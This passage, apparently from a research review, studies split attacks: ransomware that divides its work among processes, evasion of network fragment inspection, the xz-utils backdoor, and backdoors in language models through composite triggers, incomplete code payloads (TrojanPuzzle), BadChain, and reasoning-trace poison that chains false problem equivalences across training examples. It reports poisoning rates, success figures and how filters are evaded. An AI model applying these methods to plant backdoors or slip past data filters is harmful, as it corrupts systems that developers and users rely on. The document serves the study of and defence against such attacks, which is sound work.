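Dividing the work among more processes doesn't change the total amount of work or what happens to each file, so LaPointe built two classifiers that ignore which process did what. One was the part of ShieldFS that adds up activity across the machine, which he allowed to raise an alarm by itself. The other classified files based on how much of a file the machine had read in a ten-second window, how much it had then overwritten, and how the file's entropy had changed.

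He reported that the machine-wide classifier had a recall (true positive rate) of 99.2% and a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 100%. The file classifier misclassified some individual files, but it detected whether ransomware was present with 100% recall and precision after the ransomware had encrypted about ten files.

These results come from recordings of ransomware that was not split. LaPointe expects them to carry over to split ransomware because neither classifier uses information about individual processes, which he says makes them "theoretically immune" to splitting. He tested this directly on only one recording, of the *Naked Sun* prototype. The machine-wide classifier detected it, but only after the prototype had encrypted 11.25% of the files.

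The machine-wide classifier may also do worse on a computer in normal use. Most of the ordinary programs in the ransomware recordings had apparently been opened and then left idle, so the recordings contain little of the activity that could cause errors. The classifier had also learned to raise an alarm whenever nearly every file had been touched, which a backup program might do every night. Control-flow integrity relies on a description of what a single program should do, but nobody has such a description for all the programs on a computer together, so the classifier depends on how realistic its examples are.

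Detecting that ransomware is present is enough to justify shutting the machine down, but stopping only the ransomware requires identifying its processes, which proved much harder. LaPointe gave a process one point for each attacked file it had read and another for each it had written. A low threshold flagged many harmless processes, while a high one found 95.8% of the ransomware processes with a precision of 92.4%. By then, however, about 300 files had been encrypted, on average 6.8% of the files on the machines he considered.

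The scores also made the detector vulnerable to process splitting again. The file classifier still recognizes the damage, but if enough processes split the files among themselves, none of them collects enough points to cross the threshold.

### Looking for repetition

*ERW-Radar* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for repeated file activity, which remains even when each process does only a modest amount of work. Ransomware that imitates ordinary programs usually follows a limited number of prepared patterns, and it has to repeat those patterns to encrypt a great many files. People using a web browser or a word processor rarely repeat the same sequence of file operations for long. The detector compares the most recent file activity with a longer history and raises an alarm when similar segments keep recurring.

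Some legitimate programs are repetitive too, especially those that compress files. A separate component therefore examines the contents of new and recently changed files. Each byte in a file has one of 256 possible values. In encrypted data all of them are about equally common, while in most other files some values are much more common than others. The component measures the difference with the chi-squared statistic:

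χ² = Σ (Nᵢ − L/256)² / (L/256)

L is the number of bytes examined, Nᵢ is the number of times the value i occurs, and the sum runs over all 256 values. If a sample of 2,560 bytes is random, each value should occur about ten times and χ² will usually be near 255. If the sample uses only 64 of the values, 40 times each, χ² is 7,680. The component also uses the full distribution of values, because an attacker could add less-random data to bring χ² closer to that of an ordinary file.

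The team collected 910 ransomware samples from 2018 to 2024, of which 132 used some method of avoiding detection. The behavioural part of ERW-Radar was 96.18% accurate on those 132, with a false positive rate of 5.36%. It took an average of 0.4 seconds to detect the ransomware, which had encrypted about three files by then. The complete system used about 5% of the processor's capacity.

A false positive rate of 5.36% would be tiresome for users. The researchers ran the behavioural part for a week on ten computers in everyday use, and it produced 173 false alarms, about two and a half per computer per day. The added content check reduced these to 17, roughly one per computer every four days, and also caught the samples the behavioural part had missed.

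Only seven of the 132 samples split their work among processes. Zhao and colleagues report a recall of 96.31% for them, which seems to be calculated over segments of activity, since seven programs could not produce that percentage. Five of the seven belong to Conti and Ryuk, two families used in real attacks, which run the encryption in one process and supporting tasks in others. Only the other two, both research prototypes, may have split the encryption itself. The detector's recall on these was 95.3%, but two prototypes are too few to show how it would perform against a wider range of split ransomware.

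### Attacks divided among packets

The same problem arose much earlier in computer networks, which carry data in small units called packets. A network intrusion detection system copies passing packets and searches them for signs of an attack, often a particular piece of text. Suppose the text is "steal". If one packet ends in "ste" and the next begins with "al", searching each packet separately finds nothing. Unlike a process that only writes files, neither packet looks odd, because the split falls inside the pattern the defender is looking for.

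The receiving computer puts the message back together, using numbers that show where each piece belongs. The monitor could do the same and search the complete message. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found that none correctly handled fragmentation, in which a packet is broken into smaller pieces. Some of the faults they describe are programming errors that a vendor could fix, such as assuming that the pieces always arrive in order.

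A monitor without such errors would still have other problems. Two fragments can overlap and contain different data for the same part of the message. Windows NT always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux sometimes replaced it with the newer data. A monitor that follows one rule will reconstruct a different message from a computer that follows the other, and may search a harmless version while the computer receives the attack. Ptacek and Newsham call such cases ambiguous because the packets alone don't show how the receiver will handle them. The monitor would also need to know the receiver's operating system and, in other cases, the route the packets take.

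Reassembly also takes a lot of memory, because the monitor has to store incomplete messages for every computer it protects. If it runs out, the network continues to carry traffic that nobody is inspecting. Software on the receiving computer can observe what happened there much more accurately, though it misses some low-level network activity. The tested products are from 1998, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The problem of ambiguous packets does not depend on the product, however, because inspecting the whole message works only if the defender reassembles it the same way the target does.

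### The xz-utils backdoor

On 29 March 2024 a software developer announced that someone had hidden a backdoor (in the older sense of a secret way into a computer) in xz, a Linux compression package. The announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes an attack whose parts were in different places. Most of the harmful code was in two files in the project's public repository, disguised as test data. The name of one marked it as deliberately corrupt. Compression projects have good reason to keep such files, because they need to test how their software handles damaged input.

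The test files did nothing by themselves. The instruction to use them was in a build script, which runs when someone turns the source code into a working program. That instruction appeared only in the packages that the project released for others to build from, so anyone who read the public repository would have found unreadable test files and nothing that opened them. When a Linux distribution built the released package under the right conditions, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to the compression library.

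The hidden code targeted the OpenSSH server, which handles remote logins. OpenSSH does not use the compression library directly, but Debian and several other distributions modify it, and their changes cause it to load the library. The hidden code then took over a function that the server calls when it checks a user's key. Freund had not yet worked out exactly what the code allowed, but thought it probably gave an attacker some form of access or a way to run commands remotely.

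He was not looking for malware, and described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. Over several weeks he had noticed that logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processor time, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. A login attempt that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the compression library and first suspected Debian's own package, then found that the problem came from the xz project itself. By then the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux distributions.

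Freund's discovery resembles the approach Ramilli and colleagues had recommended, since he noticed an effect of the assembled attack, but he did so by luck and persistence. The parts had also left traces. The build script in the release differed from the public source, and no test in the first affected version used the two "test" files. Neither trace was visible in a test file alone, which looked like any other compressed data, so a reviewer would have had to compare the release with the repository or check which tests used which files.

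## What did earlier split attacks on machine-learning models show?

Researchers were splitting attacks on machine-learning models into parts several years before anyone tried it with reasoning traces. A backdoor has a trigger and a payload, the harmful output that the trigger sets off, and either can be split. A 2020 attack divided the trigger among several participants in a joint training project. In 2023, one group divided the trigger between two parts of a prompt, and another left the most suspicious part of the payload out of the poisoned data. All three attacks worked in experiments, but researchers have since explained the first attack's success differently, and newer defences work well against the second.

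### A trigger divided among participants

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. Phones can use it to improve next-word prediction without uploading what people type. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each one trains it on local data and returns an update, a set of changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these updates to make the next version. It never receives the data, so it can inspect only the updates. A participant who trains on poisoned data may plant a backdoor in the shared model.

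Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*, split a trigger for image classifiers (a small pattern of pixels) among four attackers, who each trained with one piece. No participant trained on the whole pattern, yet the finished model responded to it more strongly than to any single piece. The researchers compared this with a single attacker who used the whole pattern. On a set of handwritten digits, both attacks succeeded at first, and the other participants' updates then gradually weakened the backdoor. After 50 rounds, the split attack still succeeded 89% of the time, against 21% for the single attacker.

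Xie and colleagues also tested two defences that change how the server combines updates. RFA replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, which a few extreme updates cannot move far. FoolsGold checks for participants whose contributions are suspiciously similar, since one attacker may be running several of them. They reported that the split attack evaded both defences, and argued that a small piece of a trigger is harder to notice than a whole one.

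The split attack had used four attackers and the unsplit one only one, but many later papers built on the idea that splitting makes a backdoor stronger and stealthier. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. They then made that comparison in 875 training runs. Adding attackers always raised the success rate, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect once both versions were equally well tuned, from a loss of 16.5 points to a gain of 18.5, depending partly on how the pieces were arranged.

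They also repeated one of the original experiments. After 100 further rounds, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had injected poison once, much as Xie and colleagues had found. But four attackers who each had the whole trigger beat that single attacker by 22.8 points, and one attacker who injected poison four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The original advantage seems to have come from injecting poison four times, whether each injection contained part of the trigger or all of it.

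The individual pieces were also harmful. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger. Training implanted the backdoor in 43 of 60 such models, and a subset of the pieces could activate it in all 43. In 19 of them, one piece alone succeeded at least 80% of the time. This resembles process splitting in ransomware, where each process does less of the same harmful work.

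Lian and colleagues tried four defences that act while the server combines updates, and they filtered split and whole triggers alike. Neural Cleanse, which repairs the finished model, gave a more mixed result. It works backwards from the model's behaviour to a likely trigger, which the defender then trains the model to ignore. It suppressed the single pieces along with the whole trigger, but with one arrangement of the pieces, the split backdoor's success rate stayed 23 points higher than that of an unsplit one.

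Many researchers have used the 2020 attack as a test case, but it is still hard to say how well other defences work. Lian and colleagues examined 15 of these papers, 11 of which proposed defences, and all 15 measured success only with the whole trigger. A defence could pass that test even if a single piece of the trigger still worked. The experiments by Lian and colleagues cover only small image patterns and a server that starts from plain averaging, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

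### A trigger divided within a prompt

In the second kind of attack, the attacker trains a language model and offers it to others. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, used prompts made up of an instruction, such as to judge whether a tweet is hateful, and an input, such as the tweet. Their trigger was a pair of common words, one in the instruction and one in the input. They designed the backdoor to activate only when both words were in place, so that ordinary users would rarely set it off by accident.

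In one test, with 3% of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded on every prompt that contained the full trigger. Incomplete or misplaced triggers activated the attack at most 2.06% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy did not drop. With 10% poisoned, the success rate was close to 100% for all five models and three text datasets. Attacking larger models took more poisoned data. A version of the attack that split the trigger between an image and a question about it succeeded more than 92% of the time, with a false activation rate below 10%.

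The models did not require both words by default. In a simpler version of the attack, the word in the input alone set off the backdoor on up to 99.96% of prompts. The federated models had also responded to parts of a trigger, so an attacker who wants a backdoor that needs every part apparently has to train the model specifically to require them all.

Huang and colleagues measured how conspicuous the trigger was by its effect on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The table gives the increase for one of their datasets, a collection of short emotional messages. Only figures in the same column are comparable.

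| Trigger words | Instruction checked alone | Input checked alone | Whole prompt checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the instruction | 505 | 0 | 14.5 |
| One, in the input | 0 | 572 | 11.6 |
| Two, both in the instruction | 1,601 | 0 | 30.5 |
| Two, both in the input | 0 | 1,294 | 22.3 |
| Two, one in each (the composite trigger) | 505 | 572 | 27.0 |

The composite trigger is no more conspicuous than a single word to a defender who checks each component separately, but about as conspicuous as two words in the same place to one who checks the whole prompt. Splitting the trigger therefore helped only against part-by-part inspection. The results for the tweets were similar, while those for a third dataset were less clear.

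The defences that Huang and colleagues tried did badly at recognizing the trigger, even with both of its words in view. ONION removes each word from a prompt in turn and discards those whose removal makes the text much less surprising. It removed none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12.1% of those in the inputs. IMBERT, which looks for words that receive unusual attention inside the model, left the attack's success rate above 95%. STRIP, which the researchers adapted for the version with images, had a true positive rate below 30% at a false positive rate of 10%.

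Later defences have done much better. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is designed for adapters, small add-ons that people download to adjust a model they already trust. It monitors activity inside the model while the model reads the whole prompt, and looks for unusually large, concentrated spikes. It rejected 98.49% of prompts with a trigger and 3.41% of clean ones. Those figures combine five kinds of backdoor in equal numbers, only one of which was composite. Even if every triggered prompt it missed had been composite, it would still have caught about 92% of the composite ones.

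A defender who has the training data can also look for the poison there. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) filters examples by how each would change the model. It found every example poisoned with a composite trigger in four question-answering datasets, and the attack's success rate fell from between 91% and 96% to zero. ONION, tested on the same attack, left the success rate between 1.48% and 92.97%. The GradSentry filter was less precise on one dataset, where its scores imply that nearly half of the examples it flagged were clean. It also would not help someone who downloads a finished model without its training data, the situation Huang and colleagues had in mind.

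### A payload with a piece missing

Code-suggestion models complete programs as a programmer types. Their developers train them largely on public code that few people have checked, so an attacker who publishes poisoned code may be able to make a model suggest insecure code to others. That code might, for instance, let a website's visitors read files that should be private.

An earlier attack of this kind put the insecure code directly into the poisoned files. Static analysis, which checks code for known mistakes without running it, is well suited to finding such files. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) applied an existing static analysis rule for one common mistake and found every poisoned file. They designed two attacks to avoid this detection. The first, Covert, places the insecure code in comments and documentation, which static analysis tools usually ignore, but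 a text search would still find it. The second, TrojanPuzzle, hides code in the same places but leaves out the most suspicious part. The poisoned model takes the missing part from what the programmer has already written, where it often occurs for innocent reasons.

The team fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned, and tested it on four kinds of security flaw. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the model's suggestions for a prompt contained the intended flaw.

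| Attack | Insecure code in the poisoned files | Checks that can find it | Success in 10 suggestions | Success in 50 suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | Complete, as working code | Static analysis, text search | 41.88% | 56.88% |
| Covert | Complete, in comments and documentation | Text search | 41.25% | 54.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | Incomplete | Neither, unless the defender can guess what remains | 20.42% | 38.54% |

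Moving the code into comments barely lowered the attack's success rate, but leaving part of it out halved the success rate in ten suggestions. The original model already gave an insecure suggestion for about 4% of the prompts, so the poison did not cause all of the remaining successes. Doubling the number of clean files barely changed TrojanPuzzle's result, in line with what Souly and colleagues later found.

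Many of the poisoned files were still near-duplicates of one another, so a defender could find them by comparing files, although Aghakhani and colleagues expected attackers to find a way around this. Other researchers had tried to detect the earlier attack's poisoned files by looking for anomalies in how a model represents them, but those methods flagged too many clean files.

Aghakhani and colleagues also tested fine-pruning, which repairs a poisoned model by removing the neurons that clean data rarely activates and then training the model further on clean data. For one of the four flaws, it reduced TrojanPuzzle's success rate in ten suggestions from 55% to 25%, but slightly weakened the model's general coding ability. The earlier attack's success rate fell from 80% to 55%. The repair took longer to work if the supposedly clean data contained even a few poisoned files. With ten such files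 among 10,000, TrojanPuzzle's success rate was still 55% after three passes through the data, compared with 37.5% when all the data was clean.

### Comparison with split malware

As with split malware, the attacker made every poisoned part for the attack, and the defences that failed examined something smaller than the whole attack. A filter that searches for a complete piece of insecure code misses an incomplete one, much as ShieldFS missed functionally split ransomware. The parts also left traces that a different method could find. The gradient-based filter catches composite backdoors while scoring each training example separately, just as De Gaspari and colleagues' retrained detector still assessed one process at a time.

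Splitting ransomware doesn't reduce the damage it does, but a model has to learn an attack from its parts and may learn less from them. Splitting made TrojanPuzzle half as successful. It weakened the federated attack much less, but mainly because each piece was already a nearly complete attack.

The main difference between a composite trigger and split malware is that the backdoor needs both trigger words in the same prompt, so a defender who checks the whole prompt has the entire trigger in one short text. The activity of split ransomware is mixed with everything else on the computer, and a network monitor may reassemble a message differently from the machine that receives it. A defender who runs the language model can avoid the reassembly problem by observing the model as it reads the prompt. Inspecting the whole is therefore unusually practical for composite triggers, though the early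 defences show that it still needs a good test for what a trigger looks like.

In federated learning, the server sees both the individual updates and their average, so it could in principle inspect either. Some later attacks coordinate the updates so that each one looks ordinary while their average still carries the backdoor. Lian and colleagues note that checks on the average or on the model's behaviour should be less vulnerable to these attacks, but hardly anyone has tested them against such attacks. Some systems use secure aggregation, a privacy technique that reveals only the combined update, so the server cannot inspect the individual updates.

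TrojanPuzzle is in one way closer to return-oriented programming, because it takes its missing piece from the victim's own legitimate code. Even a defender who read all the poisoned files together would not find the complete payload, which exists only once the model has combined what it learned with the programmer's work. Martin and Yeung (2024) already applied the analogy to language models in *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)*, which named an attack on prompts after return-oriented programming.

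In the federated and composite attacks, a poisoned training example still pairs some or all of the trigger with the output the attacker wants, so a filter can look for that pairing. Decomposed reasoning poison removes the pairing by altering only the reasoning traces.

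## What happened when reasoning poison was split across training examples?

Earlier backdoors for reasoning models depended on adding a trigger to the user's question. In *BadChain*, Xiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) attacked models this way without changing their training data. Prompts often include a few worked examples to show the model how to reason. The researchers altered some of these examples. They added a trigger (a meaningless string of characters or a rare phrase) to the question, inserted an extra step at the end of the reasoning, and changed the answer to match. In arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplied the correct result by 2.1. If the user's question also contained the trigger, the model usually added the same step to its own reasoning.

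Across six reasoning tests, the attack succeeded on an average of 97.0% of questions against GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and on 76.6% to 87.1% against three weaker models. An older attack that changed the questions and answers but added no reasoning step succeeded at most 18.3% of the time, so the altered reasoning seems to explain the higher success rate.

The answers also followed the altered reasoning closely. On a test of school arithmetic with one of the triggers, the attack succeeded on GPT-4 97.0% of the time, and the final answer was exactly the one the attacker wanted 89.0% of the time. GPT-4 got 91.2% of these problems right without the attack, so its ordinary mistakes account for nearly all of the gap between 97.0% and 89.0%.

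### Backdoors that need an added trigger

Other researchers planted similar backdoors through training. In *ShadowCoT* (2025), the trigger is an added phrase that sounds like an ordinary instruction, and it leads the trained model to reason toward a false conclusion. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), the trigger makes a model skip its reasoning and answer immediately. In *BadReasoner* (2025), each added copy of the trigger produces another round of unnecessary refinement, which wastes the user's time and money.

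All of these attacks need someone to get the trigger into the user's question. Chaudhari and colleagues point out another weakness in most attacks of this kind, which combine a trigger, flawed reasoning and a wrong answer in the same training example. A defender could find such examples by checking the answers.

The model itself can also learn to detect an added trigger. In *Critical-CoT*, Truong and Le (2026) repeated the BadChain attack on two newer open models, and the malicious step appeared in 82% of traces from GPT-OSS-20B and 87% from Qwen3-14B. After they fine-tuned the models on about 1,000 examples in which the reasoning points out suspicious text and ignores it, the malicious step appeared in fewer than 1% of traces, even with triggers that were not in the defensive training. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly flagged only 1% of clean questions. The defence worked about as well against backdoors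 planted by fine-tuning.

However, Truong and Le designed their defence to recognize abnormal text and did not test it on backdoors triggered by a topic or meaning. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against decomposed reasoning poison, which adds no text to the question.

### What the attack splits

In their experiments, Foerster and colleagues split up a chain of false claims that one problem is equivalent to another, putting one link in each poisoned training example. The trigger is a whole question, an ordinary mathematics or programming problem. They write in their abstract that the attack "splits the trigger across multiple, individually harmless components", but that sounds like the composite backdoor, which activates only when two trigger words appear in different parts of a prompt.

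For example, solving each of the four problems in their first set means finding the remainder when a product of x numbers is divided by 1,000, which is the product's last three digits. The first problem uses the whole numbers from 1 to x. The second uses the first x Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each number is the sum of the previous two). The third uses the Lucas numbers, which follow the same rule but start with 1 and 3, and the fourth uses the Mersenne numbers, which are each one less than a power of two. The problems look alike, but for x = 5 the answers are 120, 30, 924 and 765.

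A poisoned example asks one of these questions. Its trace starts on that question, then switches to the next one in the set, on the claim that the first amounts to the second. This switch is called a hop. The final answer is still the solution to the original question.

Each training example contains only one link, from the first problem to the second, the second to the third, or the third to the fourth. If the trained model starts with whole numbers and ends up multiplying Lucas numbers, it has combined links that appeared only in separate examples.

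The attack therefore splits the unwanted behaviour but not the trigger, and any wording of the question will set it off. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) miss this distinction in *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of reasoning backdoors. They group the attack with ShadowCoT because both corrupt intermediate steps, and remark that such attacks need carefully crafted triggers, which is true of ShadowCoT but not of this attack. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it more accurately as an attack that uses topics as triggers.

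The components are also probably not "individually harmless". Each contains a false statement that someone who knows the mathematics could spot. Each can also lead a trace astray without the rest of the chain, since one hop is enough to take the model to the wrong problem.

### How the researchers tested it

Foerster and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. They fine-tuned it on the 1,000 clean examples of the s1 dataset plus 60 to 210 poisoned ones, so the poison made up 5.7% to 17.4% of the data. To save computing power, they trained an adapter instead of adjusting all the model's parameters.

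They repeated the experiment with two more sets of related problems, which are closer to programming exercises.

| Set | First problem | Second problem | Third problem | Fourth problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Whole numbers | Fibonacci numbers | Lucas numbers | Mersenne numbers |
| Intervals | Choose as many intervals as possible with no overlaps | Remove as few intervals as possible to end all overlaps | Find how many rooms a set of meetings needs | Find the fewest arrows that burst a row of balloons |
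| Subsequences | Find the length of the longest increasing subsequence | Remove as few numbers as possible to leave an increasing sequence | Count the longest increasing subsequences | Find the longest subsequence that rises and then falls |

For each set, the researchers asked the trained model 400 questions, 100 for each problem. The questions varied in wording and used numbers that did not appear in the poisoned examples. The fourth problem had no link to a later one, so its questions could only test whether the model also hopped backwards.

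The researchers counted a trace as poisoned only if it ended on one of the other problems in the set. They excluded traces that mentioned another problem and then dropped it, and traces that moved on to something unrelated, because models without a backdoor produce these too. They counted an answer as poisoned only if it was recognizably about a different problem from the one in the question.

The researchers first graded the traces with fixed rules and a second language model, then checked by hand every backward hop and every trace with more than one hop. The automatic grader made so many mistakes on the interval and subsequence problems that they read almost every trace for those. Some of these problems are steps towards solving others. For instance, finding the longest increasing subsequence is a sensible first step in working out how few numbers to remove from a sequence, so a trace that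 does this and then returns to the question is not faulty.

### Many detours and few wrong answers

The model learned to switch to the wrong question in its reasoning, and did so more often as the amount of poison grew. It was much less likely to answer that question than to switch to it.

| Problem set | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Traces that ended on another problem | Answers to the wrong question |
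|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% |
| Products | 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% |
| Products | 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% |
| Intervals | 210 | 17.4% | 41.25% | 9.25% |
| Subsequences | 210 | 17.4% | 35.75% | 8.25% |

The three runs with the most poison produced 22 or 23 wrong-question answers per 100 hops, although their hop rates differed considerably. The highest share of wrong-question answers in any variant Foerster and colleagues tried was 19.25%. Chaudhari and colleagues, four of whom also worked on this experiment, later summarized its success rate as 5% to 15%, which roughly describes the answers but not the traces.

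The 63.75% includes questions about the fourth problem, which had no link to follow. Foerster and colleagues also report 85% for the first three problems, but they appear to have divided the same 255 traces by 300 questions instead of 400, with backward hops still included. The rates for the individual links are clearer. With 210 poisoned examples, the model hopped from the first problem to the second on 80% of questions, from the second to the third on 79%, and from the third to the fourth on 70%. It did about as well on numbers it had seen in training, so it had not simply memorized particular questions.

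The full chain rarely appeared. Across the different amounts of poison, chains of two hops occurred on 0–6% of the questions where they were possible, and chains of three on 0–3%. With 210 poisoned examples, 83 of the 100 traces for the first problem moved to a later one, but only three got past the second problem. When the researchers asked about the second problem directly, 79 of 100 traces hopped to the third. So the model usually hopped onward from the second problem when it started there, but only about 4% of the time when it had arrived by hopping.

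Each link in this experiment worked fairly well alone, but the links seldom combined, whereas the fragments in return-oriented programming run in sequence as reliably as any other code. The experiment shows that a model can join pieces it saw only in separate training examples, but with success rates this low, it is more a proof of concept than a working attack.

The model also learned things that were not in the data. With 210 poisoned examples, about 5% of the traces for the product problems hopped backwards, for example from the Mersenne numbers to the Lucas numbers. Six traces hopped from the first problem to one about Fermat numbers, which was not in the set. Others mixed several problems into a new one, or defined the Lucas numbers with the formula for the Mersenne numbers. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to switch between similar-looking problems, as well as the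 three intended links.

### A published trace with two hops

In one of the interval traces, the reasoning drifted far without affecting the answer. The task was to find the fewest intervals to remove from a set of three (−18 to −13, −16 to −8 and −6 to −5) so that none overlap. Only the first two overlap, so removing either one is enough and the correct answer is 1.

The trace starts well, apart from a sorting mistake that is then corrected. It concludes that at most two of the intervals can stay and one must be removed. Trying each removal in turn confirms this, and some other methods give the same result.

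In the middle of another check, the trace introduces a false claim, that the number of removals equals the number of rooms needed if the intervals were meetings. It works through the meetings in order and gets an answer of two rooms. It then returns to the original method, with a comment that the meeting-room approach seems wrong for counting removals. Before finishing, it introduces a second false claim, that the number of rooms equals the number of arrows needed to burst balloons that cover the same intervals. The rest of the trace describes the balloon method several times, tests it on an invented example, and ends with an answer of two arrows.

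The answer section begins with the three intervals, sorts them again, finds that two can stay, and gives the correct answer of 1. It doesn't mention rooms or arrows. If it had followed the reasoning, the answer would have been 2.

The interval example is more informative than many of the product examples because its two problems have different answers, so the correct result shows that the model went back to the question. In the product problems, the products of the whole numbers and of the Fibonacci numbers both end in three zeros for every x from 15 upwards. A model could then solve the wrong problem and still give the right answer, so the answer alone wouldn't reveal the hop. Foerster and colleagues note that this could make the backdoor harder to notice.

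In BadChain, by contrast, GPT-4's answers almost always followed the extra step. One difference is that BadChain's examples ended with a wrong answer that matched their reasoning, while every example here paired a misleading trace with a correct answer. A model that imitated these examples perfectly would make the hop in its reasoning and then answer correctly.

### Effects on other questions

A user who tested the poisoned model on standard benchmarks would probably not have noticed anything wrong. The original s1 model solved half of the 2024 competition problems, 92.6% of a set of 500 mathematics problems and 56.6% of 198 difficult science questions. Foerster and colleagues report that their clean version did about as well, and that the poisoned models kept most of this performance. They also found no sign of the planted text in the benchmark traces, so the backdoor seems to have affected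 only the problems that triggered it.

The model did worse on those problems. With 210 poisoned examples, it correctly answered 68% of the product questions, 47% of the interval questions and 49.5% of the subsequence questions. On the product questions, 14% of its answers were about the wrong problem, which leaves roughly 18% that were wrong in some other way.

Some of this may be ordinary error, since the calculations are hard, but the poison might also have caused mistakes that the main measure misses. Some answers returned to the original question but reused a number from the detour. The researchers count these as incorrect but not poisoned, so 14% may be an underestimate.

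The results for questions the model had seen in training support the same conclusion. With 10 poisoned examples for each link, the model never hopped and got 82.5% of the product questions right. With 20 for each link, it got 68.75% right, although only 2.5% of the answers were about the wrong problem. These figures come from 40 and 80 questions respectively, so part of the drop could be chance.

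### Limits of the experiment

All the results come from one model family and one fine-tuning method. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a model's tendency to correct itself could depend on its size or ability, but they tested only one size. It isn't obvious whether larger or more capable models would correct themselves more or less. They interpret their results as a sign that reasoning gives models some protection against backdoors, while Xiang and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were more susceptible to BadChain.

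The amount of clean data was also small and never changed, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share. In a dataset with 114,000 clean examples, an attacker would need about 24,000 poisoned ones to reach a 17.4% share, but 210 might still be enough if only the number matters, as it did for the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied.

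Nobody tested a harmful goal, either. At worst, the model solved a different mathematics or programming problem from the one it was given. Foerster and colleagues describe how someone could divide an extreme policy recommendation into milder claims that each seem reasonable, but they did not train a model on this example. The low rate of wrong answers in mathematics may not apply to political arguments, which have no single correct answer for the model to return to.

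Chaudhari and colleagues did test harmful goals, and their poison, which was confined to reasoning traces, changed answers much more often than the split attack did. The altered traces taught models to insert advertisements, misstate concepts or write insecure code. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on its target tasks, in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the split attack, it did not rely on the model to assemble a chain of false equivalences. The two attacks also differ in their goals, models and data, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in success is due to splitting.

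## Can a filter that reads one training example at a time catch the poison?

Every example of decomposed reasoning poison contains a false claim that one problem amounts to another, so a filter that reads examples one at a time has something to detect even though no single example contains the whole chain. Foerster and colleagues tested such a filter on their own poison. They also considered monitoring the trained model while people use it, but the method they cite detects only about 80–90% of backdoors. That method also needs two extra model calls for every question, which triples the computation, whereas a filter on the training data has to run only once.

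### How many examples the filter flagged

The filter was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. It read each example's question, trace and answer, checked the reasoning for logical inconsistencies or breaks in flow, and described any flaw it found in one sentence. The researchers did not tell it what the poison looked like. They ran it on 210 clean examples from the s1 dataset and 210 poisoned examples from each of their three problem sets.

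| Examples | Flagged as inconsistent | Average time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (s1) | 43.9% | 55 seconds |
| Poisoned, products | 98.6% | 29 seconds |
| Poisoned, intervals | 63.8% | 57 seconds |
| Poisoned, subsequences | 66.8% | 42 seconds |

The filter missed only three of the 210 product examples. A trace that equates the product of the first x whole numbers with the product of the first x Fibonacci numbers is plainly wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 needed about half as long to judge these examples as the clean ones.

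The filter missed about a third of the poison in the other two sets. Foerster and colleagues attribute this to the problems being confusing and hard to tell apart. Some of the false claims are also close to the truth. Keeping as many intervals as possible and removing as few as possible lead to the same selection, so a trace that moves from one problem to the other takes a sensible step, although the two counts differ. The first two subsequence problems are related in the same way. In each set, the near-true claim is one of three links and accounts for a third of the poisoned examples. These claims may explain some of the misses, but the researchers do not report how many examples the filter flagged for each link.

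The bigger problem is that the filter flags 43.9% of clean examples, almost as many as a coin toss would. This makes even its near-perfect result on the product problems less impressive.

### Why clean reasoning looks inconsistent

A trace can contradict itself and still be good training data. Muennighoff and colleagues give an example in which their model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question, counts again and gets three. The second count corrects the first, and developers want models to learn to correct themselves this way. Foerster and colleagues attribute the false flags to such detours and to plain mistakes.

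The s1 dataset probably has more of both than most, because Muennighoff and colleagues discarded most questions that either of two existing models could solve, and then favoured those with long traces. The remaining traces average about 4,700 tokens per question, and much of that text is on problems that were hard for the model that wrote it.

This may be why the automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions correct. The other 46.4% is close to the 43.9% that DeepSeek-R1 flagged, but nobody has checked whether these are the same examples. They could differ, because tidy reasoning with one bad assumption can lead to a wrong answer, and an untidy trace can still end in the right one.

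The false positive rate therefore depends on the dataset as well as the filter. Muennighoff and colleagues later had DeepSeek-R1 write new traces for the same 1,000 questions, and the share of correct solutions rose to 63.0%. A filter might flag fewer of the new traces, though more than a third of the solutions were still wrong.

### Sorting the flaws by type

Foerster and colleagues next tried to separate malicious flaws from innocent ones. They took 210 clean examples and 210 poisoned subsequence examples, and asked DeepSeek-R1 to group its one-sentence descriptions of the flaws by underlying cause. If the poisoned examples had a distinctive kind of flaw, they might have formed their own group.

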